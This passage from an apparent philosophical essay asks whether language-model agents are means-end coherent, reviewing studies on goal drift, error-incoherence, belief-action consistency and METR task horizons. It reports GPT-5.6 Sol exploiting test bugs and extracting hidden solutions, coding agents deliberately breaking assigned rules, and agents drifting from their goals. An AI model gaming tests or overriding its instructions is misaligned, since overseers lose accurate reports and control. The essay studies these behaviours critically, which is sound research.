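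They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicts with the goal it was given. If so, the model may have getting the key as a minor end in itself. But a model that wrongly believed it would need the key later would move the same way, and it would have a mistaken belief rather than conflicting ends.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The maps were blurred but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

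This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates it. There are only four moves, and often two are good, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps did, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5. If the model had been acting on those maps, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues think the maps did worse because reconstructing them meant reducing each blurred position to a single square.

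Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans in the model's activations. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activations just before the model gave its answer. From activations before the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to represent something about its later moves, though only roughly. It is less clear that these representations control what the model does, because replacing parts of the activations changed its choices only when the researchers did so in every layer at once.

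### When an agent stops serving its goal

Suppose Mara does start searching at nine o'clock, finds a box of old photographs, and by ten is sorting them into albums. She is incoherent only if she still intends to file the tax return. If she has given up on it, she has a new end and is taking the means to it efficiently.

Researchers use the term *goal drift* for the corresponding change in a model, when an agent gradually stops serving its assigned goal over a long task. They usually detect it from behaviour, so the term can cover both an agent that has replaced its goal and one that has kept it but fails to pursue it. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes two failures that roughly match these. In the first, a complicated subgoal displaces a goal that the model had originally represented correctly, and in the second, the model skips checks on its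 work.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in a simulated investment fund. Each agent managed the fund's shares and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but didn't order the agent to adopt it. The main drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent invests in suitable companies. If that share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" lowered the scores considerably.

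In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profits for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then switch to reducing them directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Arike and colleagues asked the agents what their goal was at the end of each run in which they also faced pressure. GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal.

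This suggests that the drifting agents had replaced their goal, as defenders of the strict view would expect. But an agent can also answer the question by looking at the record of what it has bought, and it may not have adopted a new goal. Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with meaningless text, and found that the more of these messages there were, the worse the agents did afterwards. A single long block of filler had much less effect. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern in their own record. An agent that keeps buying oil shares because it has always bought them is acting out of something like habit, and need not prefer profits to lower emissions.

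*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly, several kept running it the same way.

Some of these cases look more like incoherence than a change of goal. In the hardest version, most models recognised that they should now maximise profits. They put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental shares they already held, although their instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. But if the models had profit as their end and understood that it required selling, they were failing to take a means to it.

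In a related test, GPT-5-mini probably misunderstood what its goal required. It had trouble sticking to the goal until Menon and colleagues made the requirement about existing shares explicit, after which it did so consistently. The clearer instructions helped most of the other models little or not at all, so misunderstanding explains their behavior less well. Nobody asked them, when they kept the shares, whether they thought they had to sell them at that point.

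### Telling a competing end from a weak pursuit

Even a model that never drifts may have other goals from the start. Everitt and colleagues warn that GD measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and to finish promptly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly conjectures that training to correct early models' wordiness may have gone too far, leading models to leave out parts of what users ask for.

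If that is right, a model that takes one measurement may be fully coherent. It has two ends, a tall tower and a short conversation, and it gives up some height to keep the conversation short. The models were allowed unlimited measurements, but that permission wouldn't remove a preference for brevity that they had acquired in training.

The best evidence of competing ends comes from agents that abandon some instructions much more readily than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents rules that favoured one value over another. One rule required them to export customers' records without anonymising them, and its opposite required them always to anonymise. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against whichever rule the agent had. GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the first rule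 without these comments to breaking it nearly all the time with them, but it almost never broke the second. If it had just been careless about following rules, we would expect it to break both about equally often, so it seems to have had protecting privacy as an end already.

Saebo and colleagues also had another model look for violations that the agents had openly planned. It found them in many of the cases where comments argued for privacy or security. It found no sign of planning when agents without any such pressure increasingly failed to follow a rule about writing passwords into the code, and those failures may have been due to a lack of ability. Even the planned violations are hard to interpret, because an agent that reads a warning about privacy law may conclude that its user would no longer want it to follow the rule.

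No comparable experiment has shown that the block-builders were trying to be brief, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could offer a model two actions that take equally few words, one plainly more useful for building the tower. A model that was only saving words would choose the useful action every time, while one that was only weakly pursuing the goal of building the tower would sometimes choose the other. Researchers could also check whether the model is brief elsewhere. If it skips a second measurement but then writes three paragraphs about its choice of blocks, brevity is a poor explanation for the skipped measurement.

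Without independent evidence of this kind, we could always invent a background goal that fit the model's behavior, as we could for Mara. We might say the model wanted a tall tower *unless that took more than one measurement per block*, but we would have to change the description every time it stopped at a different point.

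## Whether more capable models are more coherent

A model that stops at a different point each time is at least inconsistent from one attempt to the next. This matters to constitutivists because, if pursuing a goal requires coherence, models that pursue goals better should also be more coherent. Newer models can finish longer tasks than older ones, but researchers disagree about whether these models are more coherent, partly because they define coherence differently.

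### Being wrong in the same way or in different ways

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues 2026) examines whether language models' mistakes are consistent. A model that competently pursued a goal nobody intended would presumably go wrong in the same way every time, while a "hot mess" would do something different each time. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task about 30 times and divided the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its separate answers differ from that average. The total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

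Suppose two models answer the same two four-option multiple-choice questions many times. One, the steady model, always answers one question correctly and always chooses the same wrong option for the other. The other, the scattering model, is right half the time on each question and otherwise spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. Both models are right half the time overall.

We can score an answer by writing 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others, then adding up the squared differences from the correct pattern. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so each model's average error, summed over the two questions, is 2. The steady model never varies its answer to a question, so its error-incoherence is 0. The scattering model's average answer gives ½ to the right option and ⅙ to each wrong one. On each question, its average error is 1 and its squared bias is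 (½)² + 3 × (⅙)² = ⅓. That leaves a variance of ⅔, so its error-incoherence is 67 per cent. Hägele and colleagues mostly use another score, based on how far apart two probability distributions are, but found similar patterns with both.

The measure behaves oddly when an attempt can only succeed or fail. If we score a filed return as 1 and a missed one as 0, Mara's record of nine out of ten gives an error of 0.1, a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so her error-incoherence is 90 per cent. If she had filed only one return in ten, it would be 10 per cent. In general, someone who succeeds with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. A high figure means that when Mara fails, she would probably succeed on another try, not that she is bad at taking the means to her ends.

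### Errors after long reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how a model would react to being shut down or modified. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about being disconnected many times and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

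Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because those tasks were harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the longer half of the attempts at each task with the shorter half. The longer attempts succeeded about as often, but their errors were more scattered.

The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long argument can probably make more of the answer options look right than a short one can. This would be a fact about the questions rather than the models. The explanation fits software repairs less well because there are no options to argue for, although a long series of actions also has more possible outcomes than a short one.

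Longer reasoning may not in itself make errors more incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues set the models to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that the extra reasoning helps models backtrack and correct themselves. Unusually long reasoning at a fixed setting may instead be a sign that the model is stuck.

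Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers from the scattering model would cut its variance on each question from ⅔ to ⅙, and so halve its error. This works for exam questions, but if an agent deletes a customer's records in one attempt, averaging that attempt with others won't restore them.

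### Errors in larger models

The effect of size is less clear. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones, and on easy questions their errors were also less scattered. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Error-incoherence also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions in Gemma3, but not in Llama3.

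RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper overstated such results, and that the blog post announcing it overstated them even more. For Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper, replying that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of its three main comparisons. However, neither of those comparisons measures an ordinary language model at work.

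In one of them, a small survey, five people ranked 60 machine-learning models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But the raters of coherence had to consider, among other things, how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour. By that standard, anything with many ends looks incoherent, even if it takes the means to all of them. For example, no single goal explains how a woman with a job, two children and an allotment spends her week, but that doesn't make her irrational.

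The other comparison comes from an experiment with small networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks did better, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to keep up a long series of steps towards it.

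This is the paper's most direct evidence about pursuing a goal, but it has two weaknesses. The networks always chose their most likely next symbol, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place, and the variance reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. RobertM also objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. I think this is right, because a network that always stops short of the bottom of the bowl isn't necessarily aiming at where it stops. The fall in bias may then show only that larger networks are more skilful, not that they have acquired the right objective.

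### Whether scattered errors are incoherent

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if what little error it had came from variance, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts both points and says the measure is separate from how often a model fails and how consistent its successful attempts are. In the comments on RobertM's post, a member of the team behind *The Hot Mess of AI* agreed that the name had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper's earlier conference abstract uses "incoherence", while the revised version uses "error-incoherence".

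Another commenter there defends the measure's relevance, arguing that a system that competently pursues a wrong end should fail in much the same way each time, because it can identify the action that serves its end and has no reason to vary it. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a model isn't doing this. But a third commenter points out that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy. If a footballer always put her penalties in the same corner, goalkeepers would soon learn to dive there.

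The evidence is weaker still for means-end coherence. Error-incoherence compares different attempts, whereas Mara is incoherent because of attitudes she has at the same moment. A model could choose differently on each attempt without ever being means-end incoherent, if it reached a different belief each time and acted on it. A model could also skip the same necessary step on every attempt while knowing that it was necessary, and its error-incoherence would be 0. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* likewise argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

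### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied whether a model's answers to different questions about the same case were consistent. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considered whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given the patient's details. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

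For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions in separate runs. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for decisions. One simply asked for a choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest came in three forms that should lead to the same choices. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least a third, asked whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or asked whether to screen, assuming that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Someone who only wants to maximise the average payoff will say yes to all three if she thinks the probability is above a third.

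Smolin and Wilder then supposed, in the spirit of interpretationism, that a single degree of belief *z* lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision, they assumed

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted separately for each question. Since *β* is positive, the model becomes more likely to say yes as its belief gets stronger. If *α* is 2.2 and *β* is 2, it is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is about 25 per cent. A larger *β* would mean a sharper switch from no to yes around the model's threshold. The formula doesn't allow the model to have one belief when it bets and a different one when it screens.

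To test this, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions of decisions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the predictions of probability answers accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden variable made almost no difference.

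The strongest models also gave similar answers to the three forms of the same decision. Weaker ones often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily irrational. They then tried predicting decisions in a form and a domain that they hadn't used to fit the formula. This still worked well for the most capable models, but much less well for the others.

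This is good evidence that a model's decisions fit its stated estimates better as it becomes more capable. Even if the better models are just better at following instructions, a model can follow an instruction to screen above a certain probability only by using its own estimate, which is much of what coherence involves here. The estimates don't have to be accurate. A model that thought every patient was twice as likely to be ill as they really were could still do well on this test.

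The test is narrower than a test of whether a model takes the means to its ends. The model makes one choice between two options, and the question supplies any goal it is meant to have. It never has to maintain a goal over a series of steps. The averages also don't rule out individual decisions that conflict with the beliefs they are based on.

### How better models can have more scattered errors

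The two studies seem to disagree, and the difference isn't just that they tested different models, since both included Qwen3 32B and several sizes of Gemma 3. But a model's answers can fit together better while a larger share of its errors is scattered. Suppose a weaker and a better model each decide many times whether to screen the same 100 patients, and we score each decision as right or wrong:

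| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it always gets right | 80 | 90 |
| Patients it gets right half the time | 10 | 10 |
| Patients it always gets wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total error | 15 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 17% | 50% |

The better model has corrected ten consistent mistakes and is otherwise the same. It varies no more than before, but its total error is smaller, so the variation makes up a larger share of it. Similarly, errors after a correct reading made up a larger share of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors than of JEV's.

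Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that some of the variation between attempts may come from the reasoning a model does before it answers. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each run. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which run's reasoning came before them. A model's answers after one run usually predicted its decisions after another run less well than its decisions after the same run.

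So a model's reasoning might lead it to estimate a 30 per cent chance of disease on one attempt and 36 per cent on another. If its threshold for screening were a third, it would screen the patient only on the second attempt. Hägele and colleagues would count the difference as variance if one of the decisions was an error, but each decision fits the belief the model had at the time. This would happen mostly in borderline cases, which may be why Smolin and Wilder could still predict the best models' decisions so well overall.

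This explains how both results can be true, but it doesn't show why error-incoherence rose in any particular model. Smolin and Wilder tried the repeated reasoning on only two models, too few to tell whether beliefs vary less between attempts as models improve.

### Long tasks and uneven success

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's *50% horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed 50% of the time, and its *80% horizon* is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The agent may finish a task much faster than the expert, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 16 hours.

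A typical long task is to repair a complicated program in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what she has already tried. To do this, an agent must take many means in a suitable order. Longer horizons are therefore good evidence that models can keep pursuing a goal through more steps, at least in software, where METR finds most of its tasks.

The highest figures are very uncertain. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. The margins are wide even below this limit. According to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*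 (2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is no more useful. The model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions, and its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which it did this. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. A model that finds the hidden solutions may be taking effective means to its end, but that end may be getting a passing score rather than completing the task METR set.

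Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. For Claude Mythos Preview, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of just over three hours, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four. Some drop is inevitable. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or about five hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that completed only half of its 100-step tasks could still be getting each step right 99.3 per cent of the time.

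Occasional slips don't explain all failures, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model slipped at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half. The model probably couldn't do some of the short tasks at all.

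METR reports something similar about GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence would be only about 17%. Most of its failures would then be on tasks it always failed, which suggests a lack of ability more than an unsteady pursuit of the goal.

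Success is harder outside tests. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, using figures the companies published about tasks their own staff gave to AI models. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. In ordinary work, it is often unclear what someone wants, and an agent that misunderstands a request may take good means to the wrong end.

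### Doing more and wasting less

A commenter on RobertM's post suggests distinguishing absolute from relative coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to make many things work together. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with what it could achieve by rearranging them slightly. The commenter's example is Google, which can do far more than it could with fewer than ten employees but is probably less well coordinated for its size.

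Absolute coherence seems to grow with capability, since newer models complete tasks that require many more steps. More capable models' decisions also fit their estimates better, at least for single choices. Consistency between attempts improves on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the remaining errors don't reliably become less scattered as models get larger.

Relative coherence is closer to what the goal-directedness score measures, because that score compares a model's results with its own abilities. Relative coherence need not rise just because the model can do more. Suppose Mara is promoted from running one project to running six. She finishes five and never starts the sixth, although she still intends to do it and knows what it requires. She achieves much more than before, but she now has an end to which she isn't taking the means.

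## Whether these measurements can test the constitutivist claim

Mara's sixth project is a clear case of means-end incoherence only because the example stipulates what she intends and believes. Researchers have to find out what their subjects intend and believe. The table shows how far each measure establishes the four conditions, and whether it does so for a single moment.

| Measure | Intends the end | Believes the means is necessary | Believes it must intend the means now | Does not intend the means | All at one moment |
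|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-behaviour gap | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Knowing-doing gap | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Belief-action gap | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Goal-directedness score (GD) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Error-incoherence | No | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" means that the measure gives some evidence that also has other good explanations. Psychologists ask people what they intend, but often long before the time to act. Model researchers usually set a task and assume that the model has adopted it as an end, or infer what the model values from its actions. A model that picks another action has not chosen the means at that step, but it may be about to choose them. Error-incoherence fails in every column because it compares answers with a target that the researchers supply, and a system could miss that target without having any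 end.

No measure establishes the third condition, that the agent thinks it will lose its chance unless it decides now. Nobody asked the models whether they thought this, although it is what separates an incoherent agent from one that is putting something off. Combining the rows doesn't help, because one person's intention and another system's belief don't make either of them incoherent.

### From incoherent models to incoherent pursuit

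Someone might still use the model studies to argue against constitutivism:

1. Language models pursue goals.
2. They are sometimes means-end incoherent about those goals.
3. So pursuing a goal does not require means-end coherence.

The first premise is plausible for some models and some goals. For example, the model in the grid experiments fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked its way. The table doesn't support the second premise. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) and similar tests could improve the evidence. In *STOCKTAKE*, an agent restocks an inventory for 26 weeks while six hidden factors change. The test compares the agent with a player that has the same information, rather than one that can see the hidden factors, to separate what the agent didn't know from what it knew but didn't act on. This gives an estimate of how much worse the agent does when it fails to act on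 an inference. But an agent can make poor use of an inference without believing that placing any particular order is necessary.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion could mean either that pursuit doesn't require coherence *every time* or that it doesn't require coherence *at all*, and only the first follows.

A single genuine case of an agent failing to take the means to its end would refute the strict view, which implies that such cases are impossible. The agent could be a person or a machine. Such a case would not refute the graded view, which allows agents to lapse as long as they are ready to take the means to their ends. A model would refute that view only if it pursued an end without any such readiness. A constitutivist who sets a high minimum, such as taking the necessary means 85 per cent of the time, is easier to refute, because an agent could fall below that minimum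 while plainly still pursuing its end.

Other constitutivists hold only that agency makes the norm *apply* to an agent. Incoherence isn't evidence against their claim, just as an illegal move isn't evidence that chess has no rules. Fix could ignore the argument, since he thinks that only organisms can act.

### From incoherent models to models without ends

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same failures:

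1. Whatever pursues a goal takes the means it believes necessary.
2. Language models often don't take the means they believe necessary to the goals they seem to pursue.
3. So language models don't pursue goals.

The first premise is the strict view, but the conclusion is too broad even on that view. Mara, on the sofa, would lack only the end of filing tonight, and could still have the end of paying her rent. Likewise, a model that skips a step necessary for an end would lack only that end at that time. It would have no ends only if it failed this way with every goal.

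The first premise, as stated, is false on the graded view, which requires only a readiness to take the means. Defenders of that view could reach the conclusion only by showing that models lack this readiness. Occasional or even frequent failures don't show that, and one model reliably fetched the key, which is evidence that it has the readiness.

If failing often were enough to show that something has no ends, many people would also have none. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time, and in Duncan's experiments people broke rules they could recite. These results can't be compared with the models' rates, because the researchers counted different things, but they show that people often fail too.

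A defender of the argument could reply that each of us knows by introspection that we have ends. But if Mara can know by introspection that she still intends to file while she sits on the sofa, then the first premise is false. The defender could instead accept that people lose an end every time they knowingly fail to take a necessary means. That is consistent, but then these failures no longer distinguish people from models. Or the defender could point out that Mara would fill in the form if someone gave it to her. This is good evidence that Mara has the end, and researchers can look for similar evidence in a model.

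### When a missing means is the only sign of a missing end

Critics can accuse constitutivists of making their claim untestable. If an agent takes the means, it behaves as they predicted, and if it doesn't, they reclassify it as lacking the end.

Reclassifying a case is sometimes legitimate. If a man who calls himself a bachelor turns out to have a wife, we conclude that he isn't a bachelor. But we can check the marriage register without first deciding whether he is a bachelor. Constitutivists need similarly independent evidence of whether an agent has an end, beyond the agent's failure to take the means. If that failure is their only evidence, the reclassification shows only how they use the word "end".

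The paper could use at least three signs that an agent has an end. Such an agent will tend to try again after a setback, correct a slip when someone points it out, and find a new route when the first one is blocked. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, similarly holds that a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. He finds the evidence about language models inconclusive, partly because the models may also adapt to accidental features of a prompt.

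The model studies have looked for some of these signs, though seldom after a failure to take a necessary means. Everitt and colleagues tested persistence directly by asking models to build a tower from 15 blocks and making it collapse at a preset height, after which the model could rebuild it or give up. But that setback came from outside. The experiments by Arghal and colleagues come closer to a lapse of the model's own, because the model sometimes picked up a key that was useless with the door gone. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs without the door, including more than nine in ten of those in which it picked up the key, so the key may have distracted the model but did not generally make it give up.

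Li and colleagues came close to testing whether models correct their slips, but they didn't tell the models that they had made a mistake. On ordinary states, they gave fast models their own earlier answers to the factual questions and let them choose again. For four of the stronger models, this corrected between 25 and 34 per cent of the errors that had followed a correct reading, and changed 2 to 4 per cent of the right choices to wrong ones. Most of the overall benefit came from listing the questions without any answers, which is rather like Mara's sister ringing to ask about the form.

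A model that corrects itself when told about a mistake might just be suggestible. In the study by Okcu and colleagues, one sentence recommending the model's second choice usually made it switch. Researchers could check for this by also pointing out "mistakes" that the model hasn't made. If its end is guiding it, it should accept the true corrections and resist the false ones.

There is less evidence about new routes. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their grids, so the model needed different routes in different runs, but they didn't block a route it had already started on. Li and colleagues calculated that 86 to 90 per cent of the fast models' wrong choices in household tasks would add at most one step. However, the researchers worked out the rest of each route themselves, so we don't know whether the models would have found their way back.

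Each of the three signs that an agent has an end is also evidence that it is ready to take means to that end. Rebuilding a tower, for example, is a means to having a tower, and taking a new route is a means to getting somewhere. If an agent shows these signs after failing to take a necessary means, that is good evidence that it kept its end through the failure, which the strict view rules out. But the signs can't show that an agent has an end with no readiness at all to take means to it.

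So it seems that no behaviour could refute the graded view either. This problem is less serious here, because the graded view does have consequences for particular systems. It implies that a system lacks the end it announces if, in nearly all circumstances, it would show none of these signs. Someone who disagrees needs another reason to credit the system with that end, and an internal record of a goal would not be enough. The two sides may then agree on everything the system does and would do, and disagree only about what it takes to have an end.

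### Whether language models are the wrong kind of thing

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that we can't credit something with plans or goals unless it first meets four conditions:

- *Identifiability*: we can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- *Continuity*: it remains the same agent over time within a session.
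- *Persistence*: it remains the same agent from one session to another.
- *Consistency*: its descriptions and behaviour don't contradict one another, and its actions fit its intentions.

Perrier and Bennett think language models make all four conditions hard to meet. A model keeps no record of one exchange when it starts the next, and it can give different answers to the same prompt. Small changes in wording can produce large changes in what it does, and everything it learns about the world reaches it as text. They think memory and tools help but don't solve the problem. A program that gives a model "memory" adds notes to its next prompt, and the model may still contradict those notes. They don't object to using such agents, but they want developers to measure how far each one meets the conditions.

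Only one of the four conditions, consistency, bears directly on means-end coherence. A person with severe amnesia can pursue an end by relying on a notebook, so keeping one's memory in text does not obviously rule out having ends. Giving different answers in different runs is also not incoherence at a single moment.

The sensitivity to text is more worrying, as one of Okcu and colleagues' experiments suggests. They showed the model a map with part of its own reasoning about a different decision, then made it choose immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the position shown. An agent trying to reach a particular place ought to notice that the reasoning is about a different decision. But the model had no chance to check the reasoning before answering, and a person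 in a hurry might follow it too.

Perrier and Bennett expect the objection that people and companies also vary. They answer that a person persists however we describe her, and that a company persists because of stable legal practices. This answers doubts about whether a person or company stays the same over time, but not about whether it is consistent. For example, Mara's being the same person all evening doesn't make her intentions fit together.

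The strongest reply comes from Smolin and Wilder, although they were not answering this paper. Perrier and Bennett accept that how far the features of language models undermine agency is largely an empirical question. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single degree of belief predicted the most capable models' answers well, and changing the form of a decision made little difference to the strongest models. We would not expect this if nothing in the models stayed stable when the wording changed. Smolin and Wilder add that people can also be swayed by the framing of a problem, act against their stated beliefs and give estimates that break the rules of probability. Anyone who denies on these grounds that language models are normal agents has to explain why the same grounds don't rule out people.

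This is a good answer to the claim that models are too erratic to have beliefs. It is a weaker answer about ends, because the experiments involved only one-off choices. Smolin and Wilder leave to later work whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour equally well in other tasks.

### The model, the run and the role

Means-end incoherence requires the end, the belief and the missing intention to belong to the same agent. If Mara believes that the form is necessary but her sister stays on the sofa, neither of them is incoherent. With language models, it is unclear what counts as the agent.

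The agent could be the model, meaning the trained network that every run shares. It could also be a single run, which is the model together with the text it has received and produced so far, or a role that the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin discuss two versions of the role view in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). On the *instance-persona view*, a candidate mind is a stretch of one run in which the model keeps to one persona. On the *model-persona view*, a candidate mind is made up of all the stretches, across runs, in which the same model has the same persona. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), they regard the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the matter.

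The choice affects most of the evidence about knowing and doing. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models read a record of what a source had reported and what had turned out to be true. Two prompts differed only in their last line, which asked either whether the source was lying or which of two new options would pay. Qwen models often correctly said that the source reported the opposite of every result. On those same records, they accepted what it said about the new options more than 80 per cent of the time.

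If the agent is the model, a verdict in one run and a conflicting choice in another show a mismatch between two of its dispositions. If the agent is the run, one agent gave the verdict and another made the choice, and there is no evidence that the second agent had reached that verdict.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) also changes the model's role. It asks the model to judge an action as an observer, then puts it in the situation as the agent. On the instance-persona view, the observer and the agent may be different minds. Even if they are the same mind, acting against a moral judgment is akrasia. It is means-end incoherence only if the model also intended an end and believed that the action it didn't take was necessary for that end.

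*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports cancer treatment decisions in which a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out. This happened in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, depending on the model. The thought and the decision clearly belong together, since both come from a single run. But a model can mention a step without believing it necessary. In some cases the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model asked for more information instead of choosing one. It may have been putting the decision off, as Raz did with his journey to Covent Garden. A low rate isn't always a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest because it committed more readily to a treatment, often the wrong one.

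A single run seems the best candidate for what is means-end incoherent, as long as the role stays the same throughout. The attitudes have to exist together, and within a run the goal, the beliefs and the choice can all affect one another. Facts about the model are still useful in the way Mara's other evenings are. They help us predict what a run will do, but they can't make up for a belief that this run lacked.

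### An experiment in a single run

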